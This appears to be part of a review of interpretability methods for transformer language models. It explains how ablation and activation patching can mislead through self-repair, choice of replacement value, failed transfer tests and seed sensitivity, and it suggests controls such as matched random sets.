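*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, found one head in a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B, that was the most important for two tasks. Bektursun extracted layers 24 to 29 of the model's 60 layers, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small input and output stage around them so that they could process strings of bits. For each task, he then zeroed the 192 heads in these layers one at a time and measured how much the share of wrong bits rose.

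| Task | Most important head | Rise in error | Heads that raise error by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying bits | Layer 27, head 28 | 0.244 | 42 |
| Binary addition | Layer 27, head 28 | 0.215 | 70 |
| Recalling a paired item | Layer 27, head 2 | 0.097 | 1 |
| Predicting a cellular automaton | Layer 27, head 3 | 0.221 | 28 |

The top head for each of the four tasks is in layer 27. Copying and addition share a top head, while the other two tasks each have their own. In ordinary English text, the shared head also attended to matching words 2.6 times as strongly as the average head in the six layers, which is consistent with a general token-matching operation.

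However, patching this head gave a different result from zeroing it. Bektursun copied its activation from a run on one bit string into a run on another. The output matched the first string only 50% of the time, which is chance. The head may help other heads copy the bits without carrying them itself.

A few top heads also cannot perform the tasks alone. When Bektursun kept the four heads that stood out in both the ablations and the English test and zeroed the other 188, the error rose to about 0.5, the rate for random guessing, on every task. When he instead zeroed just those four, the error for recalling a paired item rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, which he attributes to alternative routes through the other heads.

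The ranking is also specific to one training run, since the same frozen layers can use different heads for a task after the input and output stages are retrained. The experiment can't show whether layer 27 is critical in the full model, because it left out the other 54 layers and used inputs that were not text.

### Reusable operations or general infrastructure

Merullo and colleagues think the overlap between circuits reflects reusable operations, such as finding a repeated word or copying one of several candidates. Li and Subramani suggest that much of it may instead reflect general infrastructure, which is the processing a model needs for almost any text. They don't rule out reusable operations, which could help explain how models handle new tasks.

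If the shared components carry out particular operations, tasks that need the same operation should overlap more than tasks that don't. The evidence on this is mixed. Li and Subramani's colour task resembles the one in GPT-2 Medium, yet its circuit overlaps with the addition circuit about as much as the two copying circuits overlapped with each other. This suggests that the shared components are general infrastructure. But under RelP, the colour task overlapped unusually strongly with the science tests, between 0.46 and 0.86. All three tasks require the model to choose a labelled option, so they may share that operation.

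Intervening on a reusable operation should also have predictable effects from one task to another. Adjusting four heads in GPT-2 Medium did, which is the best evidence here that two tasks share an operation. The patch in Gemma 4 failed, so it doesn't support the same claim about head 28 of layer 27.

As with whole layers, testing the model on ordinary writing would help to separate the two readings. If the 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B are infrastructure, removing them should also make the model worse at continuing a news article. Removing any that instead fetch the items in a question should harm the continuation much less.

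Both readings assume that a shared component does the same thing in each task, which may be wrong for MLP blocks. The neuron-level circuits for any two tasks had an overlap of at most 0.19, except those for the two science tests. The circuits for addition and a science test could therefore include the same MLP block but mostly different neurons within it.

The circuits of different tasks share a few neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has 851 neurons, and on average 25 of them also belong to another task's circuit. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about nine. A small set of neurons may well serve several tasks, but it makes up only about 3% of the addition circuit.

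## How ablation results can mislead

Ablation can understate a component's normal contribution, because later components make up for part of the loss. It can also overstate that contribution, because removing the component may disturb layers that never used its information. Both errors affect rankings of layers and heads.

### A contribution of 3.0 and a loss of 1.2

Suppose that a head directly raises the logit of "Paris" by 3.0, as measured by direct logit attribution. When a researcher removes the head, later components change their writes and add 1.8 to the same logit. The observed loss is

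3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2

Researchers call this response self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

which here gives −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8. Now take a second head with a direct effect of 1.5, whose removal triggers no repair. A ranking by ablation puts the second head first, although it normally contributes half as much.

Both measurements are correct. The head adds 3.0 in the intact model, and the model does 1.2 worse without it. Ablation therefore reflects how hard a component is to replace as well as how much it contributes.

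### Self-repair in Chinchilla and smaller models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers replaced the output of one attention sublayer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. They expected this to harm the model's prediction by at least the sublayer's direct effect, because later layers that use the sublayer's output should also be harmed. For most prompts and layers, the harm was smaller than the direct effect.

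Two responses explained the difference. In one example, removing attention at layer 18 made attention at layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. Over 1,209 prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had blamed for such responses.

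Removing an early attention sublayer had a large total effect, even though its direct effect was close to zero. Self-repair hides part of what the middle layers contribute, so it could exaggerate the contrast between early and middle layers in bypass experiments.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They tested seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, and for each head examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction.

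Part of the repair requires no response from any head or MLP block. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S, which depends on the stream's length. Removing a write usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

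Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5, a correct answer with a logit of 15, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The change is

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that this figure is rough.

The second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, for example, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

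Rushing and Nanda think that circuit research can usually find the important components despite self-repair, because a few matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when heavily repaired. Self-repair is more likely to hide components near the cut-off, which makes the last places in lists of top layers even less certain.

### Backups and counterweights

Later experiments give conflicting results about what the repairing components do in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the names task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual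 effects.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking places a random one of the eight backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that Pythia-410M responded gradually as ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time. The backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained.

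In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mainly a release of opposition that already exists. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether factual statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

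The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its partner, and measured how much other units contributed to the correct verdict. For most units, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 at the core's normal value, 0 halfway to the partner's value and −1 at the partner's value. The slope γ is how strongly the unit follows the core, and "own" is the unit's contribution at the halfway point. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core and does so less as the core's signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise.

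Of the 81 units that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well. But the researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, and they studied only one task. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here, so the 30% figure for single heads doesn't apply everywhere.

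In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's writes in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring writes was about −0.2, and the size of each correction depended on the strength of the write before it. If a researcher bypasses one of these layers, the next has less to cancel, and the result can look like repair. This can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda did find self-repair.

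### What each replacement value assumes

Zero ablation can also overstate a component's role. Suppose a head writes between 4.8 and 5.2 along some direction on every prompt, with an average of 5. The write carries almost no information about the prompt, but later layers have adapted to a value of about 5. Zeroing the head's output changes the stream by about 5 along this direction, while replacing it with its average changes the stream by at most 0.2. If performance collapses only after zeroing, the later layers may depend only on the constant value.

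The three common replacements remove different things:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Later layers work normally on a stream without this write |
| Mean | Variation around the average | The average is a normal value, and the prompts behind it don't all share the property under study |
| Resample | Information specific to this prompt | The other prompt adds nothing that helps or harms the answer |

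A single resample can easily be unrepresentative, which is why McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

Zeroing also tends to disturb normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation lowered the normalisation scale on every token they examined, while resample ablation lowered it on 91%. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation can therefore understate a component's role as well as overstate it.

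The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues makes the problem concrete. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2.5. For any replacement value v,

λ = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (partner's value − normal value)

On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 2.5 / (1 − 4) ≈ −1.67, which reverses the signal and takes the neuron beyond its value on the false statement. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives λ = 2 × 2.5 / (4 − 1) ≈ 1.67, which strengthens the signal the intervention was meant to delete. Setting the neuron to its mean over a balanced set of prompts is neutral on average, but not for every pair.

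### One responsible head or none

In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, ablating attention heads with two different replacement values led to opposite conclusions. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase appears a second time. To find which head causes this response, they ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should continue with B.

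| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but none of the heads lowers the feature when mean-ablated. The two methods can agree, though. Zero-ablating and mean-ablating head 6 both reduced a different feature by about 30%.

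Head 3 may still matter despite the mean result. The researcher averaged its output over the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 writes a similar signal whenever something repeats, the average may preserve that signal. Other heads may also be able to replace head 3. Averaging over text with and without repetition would help test the first possibility, and removing several heads together would help test the second. The researcher did not try resample ablation, and the percentages come from one run on one layer.

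### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Even a reliable ablation doesn't show what information a component carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using five families of tasks: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

The first step was to find heads whose removal harmed one task family more than the others. The next tests checked whether a probe could read the task from those heads' activations, and whether restoring a head's own activation repaired the damage from ablating it. The last test copied the activation into a different prompt.

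For example, one prompt might ask for the time two hours after 3:00, and another for the time two hours before it. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should move the answer from 1:00 towards 5:00. Four controls help to interpret any change:

- Copying from a prompt that requires the same computation as the target shows whether the effect depends on changing the computation.
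- Copying from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation tests whether the head carries the answer instead.
- A random change of the same size tests whether any disturbance would do.
- Copying the target prompt's own activation back into it should change nothing.

For clock times in Qwen, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for any other family. Restoring the leading head, head 0 of layer 0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But the control that kept the computation the same raised it by 1.338, so the head seems to carry broad information about the context rather than the choice to add.

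None of the eight heads or sets of heads that mattered while the model read the prompt passed the transfer test. In five cases, copying either barely raised the probability of the other computation's answer or lowered it. In the other three, the controls had similar effects. A head that several tasks depend on may therefore supply general context without performing an operation those tasks share.

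Quirke describes several limits of the test. It covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, with 25 items per family. In Qwen, it could detect a known task signal when the prompt left the task open, with success rising from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task. The transfer test also requires an activation to override an explicit request, so it might miss a real signal. A small model trained for the purpose gave a clear success in only one of three training runs. The results show that necessity doesn't imply transfer, but not whether other components carry a transferable signal.

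### Peaks that change with the random seed

An effect can also come from the random choices in an experiment. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same patching methods on a transformer that isn't a language model. It predicts values in a table from labelled example rows, and each of its 18 layers has three heads that move information between columns.

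In one task, the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers. The researchers replaced 25 of the numbers with noise, patched in one head's clean activation and computed

recovery = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

The noise raised some outputs and lowered others, so the average difference in the denominator was only about −0.05. If patching a head shifts the average output by −0.01, the recovery score is 20%. Under a different corruption, which added 3 to ten of the numbers, the difference was −1.81, and the same shift would score about 0.6%.

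Some heads appeared to have large peaks under the first corruption, but the peaks changed with the random seed, so Gupta and colleagues discarded those results. Their main results use the second corruption, which gives a clear difference between the clean and corrupted runs, but they generally rely on a single seed.

Ablating a head has the largest effect at layer 0 on a simple multiplication task and at layer 16 on the squared sum. The researchers tentatively attribute the shift to the squared sum being harder. But on that task the effects at the two layers were close, 0.074 at layer 16 and 0.066 at layer 0, so another seed might well reverse their order.

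They also patched the whole residual stream and recovered the clean output almost completely at every layer. They consider this consistent with a distributed representation. However, replacing the stream at every position in a layer determines all later computation, so any transformer would give the same result.

### Checking a claim of concentration

A researcher who claims that a few components account for most of a model's performance should compare them with matched random sets. Li and Subramani matched the number of heads and MLP blocks. Controls for heads should also come from the same layers. To test their search for backups, Gong and colleagues started with 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, so the original result depended on which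 heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

The result should also hold under zero, mean and resample ablation. If it appears only under zero ablation, the model may need the component's usual output without using any information in it. Holding the normalisation scale fixed is another useful test. When Gong and colleagues did this, their ranking of the backups improved, which rules out normalisation as the source of their result.

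As with repeated layers, researchers need to test the chosen components on held-out prompts that vary both the wording and the facts. Otherwise, they could mistake a head that responds to a fixed phrase, such as "is in the city of", for one that handles geography.

Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much the result depends on the sampled prompts, the added noise and the training of any probe or autoencoder. In the Gemma experiment, the researcher trained three autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Removing the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points. If two layers swap ranks between seeds, they can be treated as tied.

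Finally, ablation studies need to remove sets of layers as well as single ones. If bypassing either of two layers lowers the score by 1 point and bypassing both lowers it by 20, each can largely replace the other, but both would look dispensable in a scan of single layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers but over 200,000 sets of five, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. It takes fewer tests to bypass the top-ranked layer and then retest each of the other 31 to see which have become more important. Removing more layers also pushes the model further from its normal states, so each set needs a random control set of the same size.
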